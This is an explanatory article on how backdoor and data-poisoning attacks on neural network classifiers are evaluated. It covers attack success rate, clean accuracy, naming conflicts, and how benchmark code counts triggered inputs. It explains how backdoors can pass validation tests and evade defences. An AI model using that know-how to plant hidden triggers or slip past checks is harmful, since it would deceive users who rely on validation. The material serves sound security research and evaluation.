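# Attack success rate and clean accuracy: how backdoor attacks on neural networks are scored

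## What a backdoor is and why scoring one takes two numbers

A backdoor attack tampers with a neural network before anyone uses it, usually during training. The finished network handles ordinary inputs correctly but gives an answer the attacker chose whenever an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Two groups introduced the idea in 2017. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, built digit and traffic-sign recognisers that misread images containing a small mark or sticker. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, made face-recognition systems mistake anyone wearing a certain pair of glasses for a person the attacker had picked.

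The networks in both papers are classifiers, which assign each input one label from a fixed list. A standard example is a network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Training adjusts the network's weights until its outputs match the labels on the training images. Training doesn't use the test images, so the share of them that the network classifies correctly estimates its accuracy on new photographs. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences, reports 93.65% accuracy for one common network after ordinary training.

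Suppose an attacker wants this classifier to answer "deer" for any photograph with a small white square in the bottom right corner. The square is the trigger and "deer" is the target label. The attacker takes 500 of the 50,000 training images, pastes the square into the corner of each, changes the label to "deer" and puts them back. Somebody then trains the network as usual. Tampering with training data this way is called poisoning, and here the attacker has poisoned 1% of the data. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, surveyed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that 1% and 5% were the most common poisoning rates.

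A single network can learn both to classify clean images and to respond to the trigger. Gu and colleagues illustrate this with two networks side by side, one that classifies photographs and one that only checks for the trigger, with a final layer that lets the second overrule the first. The attacker cannot add a second network, because the user has specified the architecture, so training has to find weights that make one network do both jobs. In *Beating Backdoor Attack at Its Own Game*, Liu, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Yue (2023) split the training error on a poisoned dataset into one term for the clean images and one for the poisoned images, and a modern network has enough capacity to make both small. In the digit recogniser, Gu and colleagues found first-layer filters that seemed to detect only the trigger.

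An attacker can also plant a backdoor without altering any training images. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) studies the FLIP attack, which changes the training labels instead. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that leaves the training data alone and alters the weights of a finished network. The same scoring works for all of these attacks because it depends only on the final network's outputs.

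### The test an attacker has to pass

The scoring makes most sense as a consequence of the threat model in *BadNets*, that is, its assumptions about who does what. A user wants a network but lacks the computing power to train one, so the user sends a description of the network $F$ to an outside trainer, who sends back trained weights $\Theta'$. The user does not fully trust the trainer and keeps a private validation set $D_{valid}$. The user accepts the network only if

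$$\mathcal{A}(F_{\Theta'}, D_{valid}) \geq a^*$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is accuracy and $a^*$ is a threshold of the user's choosing. Gu and colleagues suggest three places the threshold could come from: the user's knowledge of the problem, the accuracy of a simpler model the user trained in-house, or a service agreement with the trainer. The attacker in this story is the trainer, who may add data, change the learning rate or set the weights by hand, but who never sees the validation images.

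The network therefore has to meet two requirements. It must reach $a^*$ on images the attacker has never seen, and since those are ordinary images, it must perform its intended task well. On inputs with the trigger, it must give the attacker's answer where an honestly trained network would have given a different one.

Clean accuracy measures the first requirement as the share of untriggered test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Attack success rate, or ASR, measures the second as the share of triggered test inputs that receive the attacker's label. That is usually one fixed target label, but in an "all-to-all" attack it depends on the true class. Chen and colleagues use the term in their paper, where the attacker wants a rate of, for example, over 90% with performance on normal inputs intact. Gu and colleagues instead reported the error rate measured against the attacker's labels,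 which is 100% minus the ASR. They ran ninety digit attacks, one for every ordered pair of digits, and the least successful had an error of 0.09% on triggered images, or an ASR of 99.91%.

The definition of a backdoor needs a clean model for comparison, meaning one trained by the same recipe on data without poison, because a trigger can succeed on a network that has no backdoor. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) analyses a two-class problem simple enough to solve exactly. In that problem, some triggers push inputs across the decision boundary of a classifier trained without poison, and a strong enough trigger of this kind raises the ASR to 100%. "This is not a backdoor", they write, and that seems right, because the attacker has put nothing into the network.

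Choudhary and colleagues also define the accuracy requirement relative to a clean model. If a clean classifier errs on less than a share $\epsilon$ of inputs, the backdoored one may err on at most $\epsilon + c$, where $c$ is a loss small enough to escape notice. A fixed threshold can allow a larger loss if the user sets it low. With a clean accuracy of 93.65% and a threshold of 90%, the attacker can lose 3.65 points, or 365 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, and still pass. A user with a clean model for comparison would notice the loss, but a user who could train one would hardly need an outside trainer. The fixed threshold is therefore more realistic, though researchers can run the comparison with a clean model in a laboratory.

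### Why neither number is enough

If a program that answers "deer" to everything replaced the CIFAR-10 network, its ASR would be 100%, because every triggered image would get the target label. But it would correctly label only the 1,000 deer in the test set and none of the other 9,000 images, so its clean accuracy would be 10% and no user would accept it.

An attacker can also plant a backdoor without touching the network, by changing training labels. Dey and Islam trained a clean model that scored 92.57% on ordinary test images and classified 0.1% of truck images containing the trigger as deer. After FLIP changed 3% of the training labels, models trained the same way scored 89.47% on ordinary images and classified 99.73% of truck images with the trigger as deer, averaged over three runs.

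A three-point drop in clean accuracy is large for a backdoor, presumably because FLIP attaches wrong labels to ordinary images. With the more common corner patch, the drop can be too small to notice. *Prompting the Unseen* (2024) reports 93.6% clean accuracy and 100% ASR for a CIFAR-10 network carrying the *BadNets* backdoor, against 93.7% clean accuracy for the clean model, a difference of about ten test images. Two of the other six attacks in the same comparison produced networks slightly more accurate than the clean one. A user with only a validation set cannot detect this, which is why Gu and colleagues warned that validation testing alone would not catch their attack.

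Seddik and Seddik's analysis suggests a reason. When the attacker poisons a small fraction $\pi$ of one class, clean accuracy changes only by order $\pi^2$, so poisoning a tenth as much data makes the change about a hundred times smaller. The poison moves the decision boundary, but to first order the accuracy lost on one class is offset by the accuracy gained on the other. Their model is a single artificial neuron on idealised data, so it can't provide percentages for real networks, but the pattern agrees with the measurements.

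The two numbers can also pull against each other. Gu and colleagues trained three networks to read stop signs as speed-limit signs, each with a different sticker as its trigger:

| Trigger | Clean accuracy | Stop signs read as speed-limit signs |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean model) | 90.0% | not reported |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

The bomb network has the higher ASR, at 94.2%, half a point above the flower network's. But if the user had set $a^*$ at 88%, the bomb network would have failed the acceptance test and been useless to the attacker, while the flower network would have passed easily.

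An attacker can make this trade on purpose. In another experiment, Gu and colleagues strengthened the backdoor in a US sign recogniser by multiplying the input weights of the neurons that respond to the trigger, then retrained and tested the network on Swedish signs. A factor of 20 cut accuracy on triggered signs from 61.6% to 45.1%, as the attacker intended, but it also cut accuracy on clean signs from 74.9% to 68.3%.

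A high ASR also doesn't show how much the attack reduced clean accuracy. Choudhary and colleagues' attack reached nearly identical ASRs on two CIFAR-10 classifiers, 99.5% on a small convolutional network and 99.6% on a vision transformer. But clean accuracy fell from 80.2% to 74.1% on the first and only from 97.5% to 97.3% on the second. These figures are averages over ten runs, and the convolutional network's clean accuracy after the attack varied a good deal from run to run.

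Defenders also need both numbers. Wu and colleagues plot clean accuracy against ASR and note that the attacker wants both to be high, while the defender wants high clean accuracy and low ASR. A defence can lower ASR just by ruining the network, so a low ASR alone doesn't show that the defence works. When Abad and colleagues tested defences on ImageNet-1K, a large image collection with a thousand classes, all but one either left the backdoor working or pushed clean accuracy close to zero.

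Many papers on defences omit clean accuracy. In Abad and colleagues' survey, about 65% of defences at AI conferences were published with an ASR, but only about 48% with a clean accuracy. At security conferences, the figures were about 80% and 39%. Some of these omissions are reasonable, because a method that only flags suspicious data may never produce a repaired network to test. But if a method is meant to repair the network, a low ASR is close to uninformative without a clean accuracy.

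Researchers don't agree on what clean accuracy and ASR make an attack successful. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2023), a survey of attacks on models that many participants train jointly, requires high accuracy on the main task and a "significant" ASR. *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) requires accuracy similar to a clean model's and an ASR above 50%. Chen and colleagues gave an ASR of 90% as an example. An attack with an ASR of 60% could therefore count as a success by one of these standards and a failure by another, so readers need both figures to interpret a claim of success.

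### Many names for the same two numbers

Researchers mostly agree on measuring both attack success rate (ASR) and clean accuracy, but they use different names for them. For clean accuracy, *BITE* (Gupta, Yan and Ren, 2022), an attack on text classifiers, uses CACC, while *CatBack* (2025), an attack on tabular data, uses CDA, for "clean data accuracy". Similar names can also refer to different measurements. Dey and Islam's "poison test accuracy" (PTA) counts triggered inputs that receive the attacker's label, so it is an ASR and a defender wants it low. The "poisoned accuracy" (PA) in *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (2025) counts triggered inputs that still receive their true label, so a defender wants it high.

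| Name | Quantity | Example of use |
|---|---|---|
| CA | Clean accuracy | Liu and colleagues |
| CACC | Clean accuracy | Gupta and colleagues |
| C-Acc | Clean accuracy | Wu and colleagues |
| CTA, clean test accuracy | Clean accuracy | Dey and Islam |
| CDA, clean data accuracy | Clean accuracy | *CatBack* |
| MTA, main task accuracy | Clean accuracy | *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* |
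| ASR | Attack success rate | Chen and colleagues |
| PTA, poison test accuracy | Attack success rate | Dey and Islam |
| PA, poisoned accuracy | Share of triggered inputs given their true label | *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* |

The worst offender is "BA". It stands for "benign accuracy" in Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues' *Wicked Oddities* (2024) and in *CatBack*, though the two apply it to different models. It stands for "backdoor accuracy" in Choudhary and colleagues, in Liu and colleagues and in *Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations* (2023), with a different meaning in each. Take the CIFAR-10 figures from *Prompting the Unseen*: a clean model at 93.7%, a backdoored one at 93.6%, and an ASR of 100%, here taken over images from the nine classes other than the target. The "BA" in this one experiment would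 then be:

| Source | What "BA" measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Backdoored model, clean inputs | 93.6% |
| *CatBack* | Clean model, clean inputs | 93.7% |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Backdoored model, clean inputs | 93.6% |
| *Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations* | Triggered inputs given the attacker's label | 100% |
| Liu and colleagues | Triggered inputs given their true label | 0% |

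Choudhary and colleagues' notation can also confuse readers, because they use "CA" only for the clean model. For a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10, they report a CA of 86.8% and a BA of 78.3%. A reader who took "CA" in its usual sense would overestimate the attacked network's accuracy by 8.5 points.

From here on, "clean accuracy" (CA) refers to the model under attack unless it is labeled as the clean model's. "ASR" is the share of triggered inputs that get the attacker's label, including where a paper calls it PTA or something else. "Robust accuracy", Wu and colleagues' term, is the share of triggered inputs that still get their true label. Figures published as "BA" appear under whichever of these names fits what they measure.

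## Clean accuracy: how it is computed and what it is compared with

For a trained network $f$ and $n$ ordinary test images, clean accuracy is

$$\mathrm{CA} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) = y_i]$$

where $x_i$ is the $i$-th image, $y_i$ is its true label, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false. Dey and Islam compute it this way over the whole test set. The sum covers every class, including the target class, so a deer that the network labels "deer" counts like any other correct answer. A CIFAR-10 network that gets 9,360 of the 10,000 test images right has a clean accuracy of 93.6%.

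*CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) defines clean accuracy as the probability that the network correctly classifies an input drawn at random from the clean data. This probability can't be observed directly, but the share of test inputs the network classifies correctly is an estimate of it.

### The clean model as a yardstick

A clean accuracy of 93.6% means little until one knows what the same network would have scored without the poison. Pang, Zhang and colleagues, in *TROJANZOO*, a platform for testing attacks and defences, therefore report the clean accuracy drop, or CAD. This is the difference in accuracy between a system built on a clean model and one built on its backdoored counterpart. Sun and Dai (2025), in *A Semantic and Clean-label Backdoor Attack against Graph Convolutional Networks*, give the formula:

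$$\mathrm{CAD} = \mathrm{ACC}_c - \mathrm{ACC}_b$$

Here $\mathrm{ACC}_c$ is the clean model's accuracy and $\mathrm{ACC}_b$ is the backdoored model's, both on ordinary inputs. A positive drop means the backdoor reduced accuracy.

The clean models in *BackdoorBench* show how much the starting point varies. Wu and colleagues trained four kinds of network on four image collections, without poison and with only basic training settings:

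| Dataset | Classes | PreAct-ResNet18 | VGG19-BN | ConvNeXt-tiny | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 93.65% | 92.09% | 92.4% | 96.56% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 70.97% | 66.48% | 73.46% | 84.59% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 43 | 98.11% | 98.01% | 97.60% | 98.84% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 57.81% | 44.94% | 66.11% | 76.98% |

Suppose a paper reports that a backdoored PreAct-ResNet18 has a clean accuracy of 70%. On CIFAR-10, that would be more than 23 points below the clean model, a bad result for the attacker. On CIFAR-100, the drop would be about one point. On Tiny ImageNet, 70% would be 12 points above the clean model, which would suggest that the two models were trained differently. The number of classes explains only part of the difference between datasets, since the traffic-sign dataset has 43 classes and is easier than CIFAR-10, which has ten.

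Clean accuracy also depends on the training recipe, so a clean model from another paper is a poor baseline. *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports 76% for a clean ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 and 72% after the attack. Wu and colleagues' clean PreAct-ResNet18, a closely related network, reaches 70.97%. Compared with that model, the attack would seem to have raised accuracy by about one point, when it actually lowered it by four.

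Pang and colleagues also use "clean accuracy drop" (CAD) for a second quantity. When they score a defence, it means the accuracy before the defence minus the accuracy after it, and the model may already have a backdoor before the defence. On CIFAR-10, their clean model scored 95.4% and the one with the *BadNets* backdoor scored 95.3%, so the attack caused a drop of 0.1 points. One defence, which passes every input through a second network to strip out anything unusual, lowered the backdoored model's accuracy by another 11.9 points. From here on, "drop" always means the drop caused by the attack.

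Drops can be negative, and across the eight attacks in that comparison they ranged from −0.1 to 0.4 points. *Can You Hear It?* (2021), which uses ultrasonic sounds as triggers, found that backdoored convolutional networks did slightly better than clean ones on a ten-class task, and suggested that the poisoned data helped them generalise. But convolutional networks lost accuracy on the full dataset, while LSTMs lost accuracy on the ten-class task and gained it on the full dataset. Sun and Dai attributed their own negative drops to randomness in training, which seems the safer explanation unless repeated runs show otherwise.

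### What the average hides

Clean accuracy is an average over classes, and an attack can badly damage one class without moving it much. Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, work out the arithmetic. They compare networks before and after a defender tries to remove a backdoor, but the algebra holds for any two networks tested on the same images. If class $c$ makes up a share $w_c$ of the test set and its accuracy changes by $R_c$, then

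$$\Delta \mathrm{CA} = \sum_c w_c R_c$$

With $C$ classes of equal size, a drop of $\delta$ in one class's accuracy lowers clean accuracy by only $\delta/C$. If the CIFAR-10 network gets 20 points worse at recognising deer and nothing else changes, clean accuracy falls by 2 points. The same drop in one CIFAR-100 class lowers it by 0.2 points. If another class gains 20 points at the same time, clean accuracy doesn't change.

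In one of Song and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiments, overall accuracy rose by 0.72 points after the repair, but the worst-hit class lost 24 to 26 points in each of three repetitions.

The traffic-sign experiment in *BadNets* is an early example from an attack. Gu and colleagues report the accuracy of each class alongside the average for the networks that read a stop sign with a sticker as a speed-limit sign. All the figures below are for signs without stickers, and the last row is the plain mean of the three classes:

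| Clean accuracy (%) | Clean model | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop signs | 89.7 | 87.8 | 88.4 | 89.9 |
| Speed-limit signs (target class) | 88.3 | 82.9 | 76.3 | 84.7 |
| Warning signs | 91.0 | 93.3 | 91.4 | 93.1 |
| Reported average | 90.0 | 89.3 | 87.1 | 90.2 |
| Unweighted class mean | 89.7 | 88.0 | 85.4 | 89.2 |

The reported average falls by 2.9 points, from 90.0% to 87.1%, when the bomb is the trigger. Accuracy on speed-limit signs falls by 12 points, from 88.3% to 76.3%, so the network's error rate on them doubles.

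The reported average differs from the unweighted mean because the classes differ in size. A test set with about 31% stop signs, 22% speed-limit signs and 47% warning signs reproduces all four reported averages to within a tenth of a point. With those weights, the 12-point loss on speed-limit signs contributes about 2.6 points to the drop in the average. The unweighted mean gives each class a third of the weight, so the same loss contributes 4 points, and the mean drops by 4.3 points in total.

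For the flower, the choice of average changes the sign of the result. The reported average, which is weighted by class size, rises by 0.2 points, so the backdoor does not seem to have reduced clean accuracy. But the unweighted mean falls by 0.4 points. Accuracy fell by 3.6 points on speed-limit signs and rose by 2.1 points on warning signs, which are so much more numerous that their gain outweighed the loss in the reported average. Both averages are valid, but the weighted one estimates accuracy on signs in the proportions of the test set, while the unweighted one treats each class as equally important. They are identical on CIFAR-10, where every class has 1,000 test images.

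Gu and colleagues describe the average accuracies as comparable to the clean model's and conclude that the networks would pass validation. That is fair if the user checks only the average and sets a low enough threshold. The bomb network would also fall just within the 3-point limit on clean accuracy drop that Pang and colleagues set when they compared attacks. A user who checked each class separately would have good reason to reject it.

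### Why the target class needs its own line

Every poisoned training image has the target label, so the target class is an obvious place to check for a drop in clean accuracy. The risk is clearest in a clean-label attack, where the attacker adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels unchanged. If the trigger is a white square in the corner and most of the deer in the training set have one, the network can learn to recognise deer by the square and may do worse on deer without it.

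*Narcissus* (2022) measured accuracy on the target class for three earlier clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10. To get an ASR above 90%, each had to poison about 70% of the target class, or 7% of the whole training set. Accuracy on the target class fell from 94% to around 85%, while every other class stayed above 89%. A nine-point loss on one of ten classes lowers clean accuracy by only 0.9 points, but a defender who compared the classes would see it easily. The attack introduced in *Narcissus* reached an ASR of 97.36% with only 25 poisoned images out of 50,000. The poisoned model's accuracy on the target class was 94.1%, compared with 93.6% for the clean model.

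Yu and colleagues likewise give the target class a line of its own. They attacked a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with three amounts of poison, and rounded their results to whole percentages:

| Share of training images poisoned | 0.6% | 1% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, clean model | 93% | 93% | 93% |
| Clean accuracy, backdoored model | 93% | 91% | 93% |
| Target-class accuracy, clean model | 94% | 94% | 94% |
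| Target-class accuracy, backdoored model | 93% | 93% | 92% |
| ASR | 86% | 93% | 94% |

At 2%, overall accuracy is unchanged and the target class has lost about two points. Overall accuracy dips at 1% but not at 2%, which suggests that some of these small differences are noise. Still, the extra line lets a reader rule out a nine-point loss like the one in *Narcissus*, which would not be possible from overall accuracy alone.

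It also helps to know how much of the target class the attacker poisoned. The attack is clean-label, so all the poisoned images come from the target class, and poisoning 2% of the training set means poisoning 1,000 of that class's 5,000 images, or 20%. Yu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error rate on clean inputs that depends on this share, which they call $\alpha$. The bound multiplies the error rate on the poisoned training set by $(4-2\alpha)/(1-\alpha)$ and adds a term that shrinks as the training set grows. The multiplier is 4 with no poison, 4.5 when $\alpha$ is 20% and 8.7 when it is 70%. The bound is too loose to predict a network's accuracy, but it shows that the guarantee weakens as the attacker poisons more of the target class.

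The target class isn't always the one that loses the most accuracy, at least after a repair. Song and colleagues examined 48 combinations of dataset, attack and repair method, and in 36 of them the target class was not the worst-hit in any repetition. In one of the others, it lost 52 points while overall accuracy fell by 1.91. A paper that can add only two numbers could report accuracy on the target class and on the worst-hit class. Wu and colleagues' software provides more detail with a confusion matrix, which counts how many images of each true class received each label.

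Accuracy on a single class is a coarser measure than average accuracy across classes. A Tiny ImageNet class has 50 test images, so each image changes the class's accuracy by two percentage points. The target-class accuracies that *Narcissus* reports for this dataset are all 68%, 70% or 72%, so they differ by at most two images.

### What high clean accuracy establishes

A backdoored network whose clean accuracy is close to a clean model's would probably pass validation, but it may still behave differently from the clean model on ordinary inputs. *Prompting the Unseen* reports 93.7% accuracy for a clean CIFAR-10 network and 93.6% for a backdoored one, which is 630 and 640 errors on the 10,000 test images. If the two networks misclassified entirely different images, they would disagree on 1,270 images, and the clean accuracy drop would still be 0.1 points.

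Some papers define the attacker's goal as agreement between the outputs of the backdoored and clean models, but use accuracy to measure it. Sun and Dai require the two models to give the same output on every ordinary input. Pang and colleagues describe a limit on the average difference between the models' outputs, and say that the clean accuracy drop measures "specificity", meaning whether the attack affects only inputs with the trigger. A small drop doesn't establish specificity, although a large one rules it out. Pang and colleagues partly address this with a second metric, the average confidence that the model assigns to the true class of clean inputs, which can fall even when accuracy doesn't.

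In *BadNets*, a Swedish sign recogniser derived from a backdoored US network scored 74.9% on clean signs, and one derived from a clean network scored 72.7%. Despite these similar averages, the first was much more accurate on mandatory signs (69.0% against 55.3%) and less accurate on warning signs (63.5% against 68.1%). Chance differences between training runs may account for some of this, but the average still gives little idea of how either network would classify a particular sign.

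Other changes don't affect the answers on clean test images at all. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) slightly altered clean CIFAR-100 images in a way calculated to make a backdoored network misclassify them, and measured the share that ended up in the target class. If the errors were spread evenly over the classes, this share would be about 1%. For WaNet, an attack whose trigger is a slight warping of the image, it was between 1.9% and 4.1%, and the alterations that led to the target class affected the network's middle layers partly as the trigger did. So the backdoor had made some ordinary images easier to push towards the target. This effect was not general, since the share was only 0.2% for an attack that blends a faint picture into the whole image. In the WaNet networks, some other classes also received about as many errors as the target.

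### Is it a measure of stealth?

Many papers treat clean accuracy as a measure of stealth. Sun and Dai write that a smaller drop in clean accuracy makes an attack "more stealthy", and *Can You Hear It?* introduces its accuracy comparison by noting that a backdoor should stay hidden. This is right for the user in *BadNets*, who can check the model only on a validation set.

A defender who has the training data can search it for odd patches and wrong labels, and one who has the network can run a detection method on it. Nguyen and colleagues therefore list stealthiness separately from accuracy, and judge it by how little data the attacker poisons, how hard the trigger is to see and how well the attack resists defences. Wu and colleagues use measures of image quality to assess how stealthy triggers are.

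The two ways of judging stealth can lead to opposite conclusions about the same attack. The *BadNets* attack lowered the clean accuracy of Pang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model by 0.1 points, so by that measure it is about as stealthy as an attack can be. But its trigger is a visible patch, its poisoned images carry wrong labels, and Wu and colleagues found that most defences remove it easily. It is more accurate to describe an attack with a small clean accuracy drop as hard to detect by validation testing, and to report the other kinds of stealth separately.

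## Attack success rate with one target label: which inputs are counted

The ASR of the "deer" backdoor on CIFAR-10 is the fraction of non-deer test images that the network classifies as deer when a white square is pasted into the corner. Of the 10,000 test images, 1,000 show deer and are excluded, which leaves 9,000. If the network classifies 8,910 of those as deer, the ASR is 8,910/9,000, or 99%.

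Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, write this as a conditional probability:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[f(T(x)) = t \mid y \neq t\right]$$

Here $(x, y)$ is an input with its true label, drawn from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$ that the data come from. $T$ adds the trigger, $f$ is the trained network and $t$ is the target label. The condition after the bar leaves out every input whose true label is already $t$. As with clean accuracy, researchers can only estimate the probability, using $n$ test inputs:

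$$\widehat{\mathrm{ASR}} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[y_i \neq t \text{ and } f(T(x_i)) = t]}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[y_i \neq t]}$$

A photograph of a deer adds nothing to the top or the bottom of this fraction. The reason for leaving it out is that a network with no backdoor also answers "deer" to most photographs of deer, with or without a white square. Counting those answers would credit the attacker with the network's ordinary competence. (An attack aimed at a single class, such as stop signs, needs a narrower denominator still.)

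The definition also depends on $T$, because the trigger in the test need not have the same strength as the one in the training data. Turner and colleagues poison with a faint pattern, which a person checking the data might miss, and then test with both the faint pattern and the fully visible one. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues added 115 poisoned faces to the training data, each a blend of 20% random pattern and 80% photograph. The resulting network's ASR was 1.83% when the test faces contained 10% pattern, 53.74% when they contained 20%, and 97.43% when they contained 50%.

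### Wordings that leave the denominator open

Many papers define ASR more loosely, as the share of triggered inputs that the network classifies as the target. Chen and colleagues define it as the "percentage of backdoor instances classified as the target label". Formally, this is the probability that the network gives the target label to an input from the set the attacker can generate with the trigger. For the glasses trigger, that set contains any face wearing the glasses, and the definition does not exclude the target person's own face. But their similar rate for the wrong trigger counts only inputs whose true label is not the target.

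For one of their attacks, they blended the pattern into every face in the benign dataset, which must include the target person's photographs, so those photographs were counted. Taken literally, this procedure also includes training photographs, whereas Turner and colleagues specify unseen test inputs.

Including the target person's photographs hardly changes the ASR in this case. The dataset has about 600,000 photographs of 1,283 people, so if everyone had the same number, the target person's would make up 0.08% of the total and could shift the ASR by at most 0.08 percentage points. The actual number varies widely from person to person, but even a target with ten times the average could shift the ASR by only 0.8 points.

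The same loose wording is used for much smaller sets of inputs. For an attack keyed to a single photograph, Chen and colleagues tested the photograph itself and 20 copies with random noise added. For attacks with real glasses, they tested five photographs of one person at a time. They report an ASR of at least 20% for every person, which means that at least one of each person's five photographs fooled the network.

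### Converting one rate into the other

Suppose a paper has counted the whole test set, target class included. Let $p$ be the target class's share of the test set, and let $r$ be the fraction of target-class inputs that the network still assigns to the target class when they carry the trigger. The rate over all inputs is the average of the rates for the two groups, weighted by size:

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{all}} = p\,r + (1-p)\,\mathrm{ASR}$$

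Solving for the ASR over non-target inputs gives

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{all}} - p\,r}{1-p}$$

With classes of equal size and $r$ at 100%, the paper would report these rates:

| ASR over non-target inputs | 2 classes | 10 classes | 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| 50% | 75% | 55% | 50.5% |
| 99% | 99.5% | 99.1% | 99.01% |

This problem is easy to overlook because papers that introduce attacks mostly report rates close to 100%, where the two conventions agree to within half a point even with two classes (bottom row). In the top row, a trigger that does nothing scores 50% on a two-class task.

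The gap between the two rates is $p(r - \mathrm{ASR})$, so it grows with the size of the target class and shrinks as the attack gets stronger. Usually $r$ is close to 100%, because the image content and the trigger both favor the target label. But a repair that trains the network to avoid the target label could push $r$ below the ASR, and then counting every input would make the attack look weaker. With ten classes, an ASR of 50% and an $r$ of 30%, the rate over all inputs would be 48%.

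Two-class tasks are common in work on text, such as sorting reviews into positive and negative. If the target is "positive" and half the test reviews are positive, the ASR over all inputs can't fall below 50% unless the network misclassifies some triggered positive reviews. If $r$ is 100%, an attacker could meet one standard for success given earlier, an ASR above 50%, by flipping a single negative review. With ten equally common classes, the same threshold corresponds to an ASR of 44.4% over non-target inputs.

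Defence papers have the same problem because they report low rates. Suppose two groups repair the CIFAR-10 network, and both bring the ASR down from 99% to 2% on images other than deer. The group that leaves out deer reports 2%, but the group that counts them reports 11.8%. A reader comparing the papers would conclude that the second repair left almost six times as much of the backdoor in place. On a balanced two-class task, the second group would report 51%, and its defence would appear to have half failed.

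Comparisons within one paper are safer. If $r$ is the same for every attack, counting the target class preserves their order but multiplies the differences between them by $1-p$. On a balanced two-class task with $r=1$, attacks with ASRs of 60% and 80% would score 80% and 90%. The choice also affects robust accuracy, which counts a triggered deer as correct if the network still labels it "deer".

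To recover the ASR from a rate over all inputs, a reader needs both $p$ and $r$. The value of $p$ is easy to find for a public dataset, but papers seldom report $r$. If $r$ could be anything from 0% to 100%, the rate over all inputs determines the ASR only to within a range of width $p/(1-p)$, which is about 1 percentage point for 100 classes of equal size and about 11 points for ten. With two equal classes, a reported 75% is compatible with any ASR from 50% to 100%.

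### A worked case from a software tutorial

SecML-Torch's *Poisoning Attacks*, a tutorial for a Python library that tests the security of machine-learning models, gives enough detail to work through the conversion. It trains a small network on 10,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The trigger is a white four-by-four-pixel patch in the bottom right corner, and the target label is 1. The poisoned share of the training data is 10% in the text but 20% in the code. After one pass through the data, the network correctly classifies 63.3% of 1,000 ordinary test digits.

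The tutorial then adds the patch to all 1,000 test digits, including the ones that really are 1s, and reports an ASR of 0.43. It doesn't specify what share of inputs should get the trigger, or which ones. In that case, the code in SecML-Torch's *Source code for secmlt.adv.poisoning.base_data_poisoning* adds the trigger to every input, although the comments there give the default share as 10%.

The scoring function doesn't remove them either. In SecML-Torch's *Source code for secmlt.metrics.classification*, it compares every prediction with the target label and divides the number of matches by the number of inputs, without using the true labels. An ASR of 0.43 therefore means the network labelled 430 of the 1,000 triggered digits as 1.

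The tutorial doesn't give the number of 1s among those 430 successes, but a later exercise uses the same 1,000 test digits and reports that a network mistook a fraction 0.0794 of the 1s for 0s. That is 10/126, so the test set contains 126 ones and 874 other digits. If the network still classified all 126 ones as 1 after the patch was added, it also classified 304 of the other digits as 1, and the ASR was 304/874, or 34.8%. If it misclassified all 126 ones, all 430 successes came from other digits, and the ASR was 430/874, or 49.2%. The published 43% lies within this range, but it isn't an estimate of the rate on non-target digits.

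The low end is much more likely. The later exercise trains a fresh network on the same backdoored data (under the label "normal"), and that network recognises all 126 ones without the patch. A patch that pushes predictions towards 1 is unlikely to make a network misread a 1. 34.8% is still only a good guess, because the two training runs differed: the second network had a clean accuracy of 72.4%.

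The same function gives the right answer if the user removes the target class first. The tutorial does this in the later exercise, on a different kind of poisoning, where it measures how often the network mistakes a 0 for a 1 and passes in only the 0s. A user could fix the first calculation the same way, by filtering out the 126 images of 1s before adding the patch.

### What the public code does

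Researchers often inherit a convention from the shared code they reuse. In the all-to-one setting, WaNet's evaluation script, *eval.py*, warps every test image, compares each prediction with the target label and divides the number of matches by the size of the whole test set. Target-class images therefore count as successes when the network classifies them correctly. This makes little difference for a strong attack on CIFAR-10, where a reported 99.5% corresponds to 99.4% on the nine other classes if $r$ is 100%. But a perfectly repaired network would have an ASR of about 10%, which someone running the script might take as a sign that the repair was incomplete.

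BackdoorBox, a Python toolbox of attacks and defences, seems to let users choose which inputs to count. Its example for one defence selects a metric named "ASR_NoTarget", which suggests a rate that excludes target-class inputs, but the accompanying guide doesn't define the name. According to *attacks* in TrojanZoo, the platform by Pang and colleagues, a model under the basic attack will put triggered images "of certain/all classes" into the target class. This describes the attacker's goal but doesn't specify which inputs belong in the denominator.

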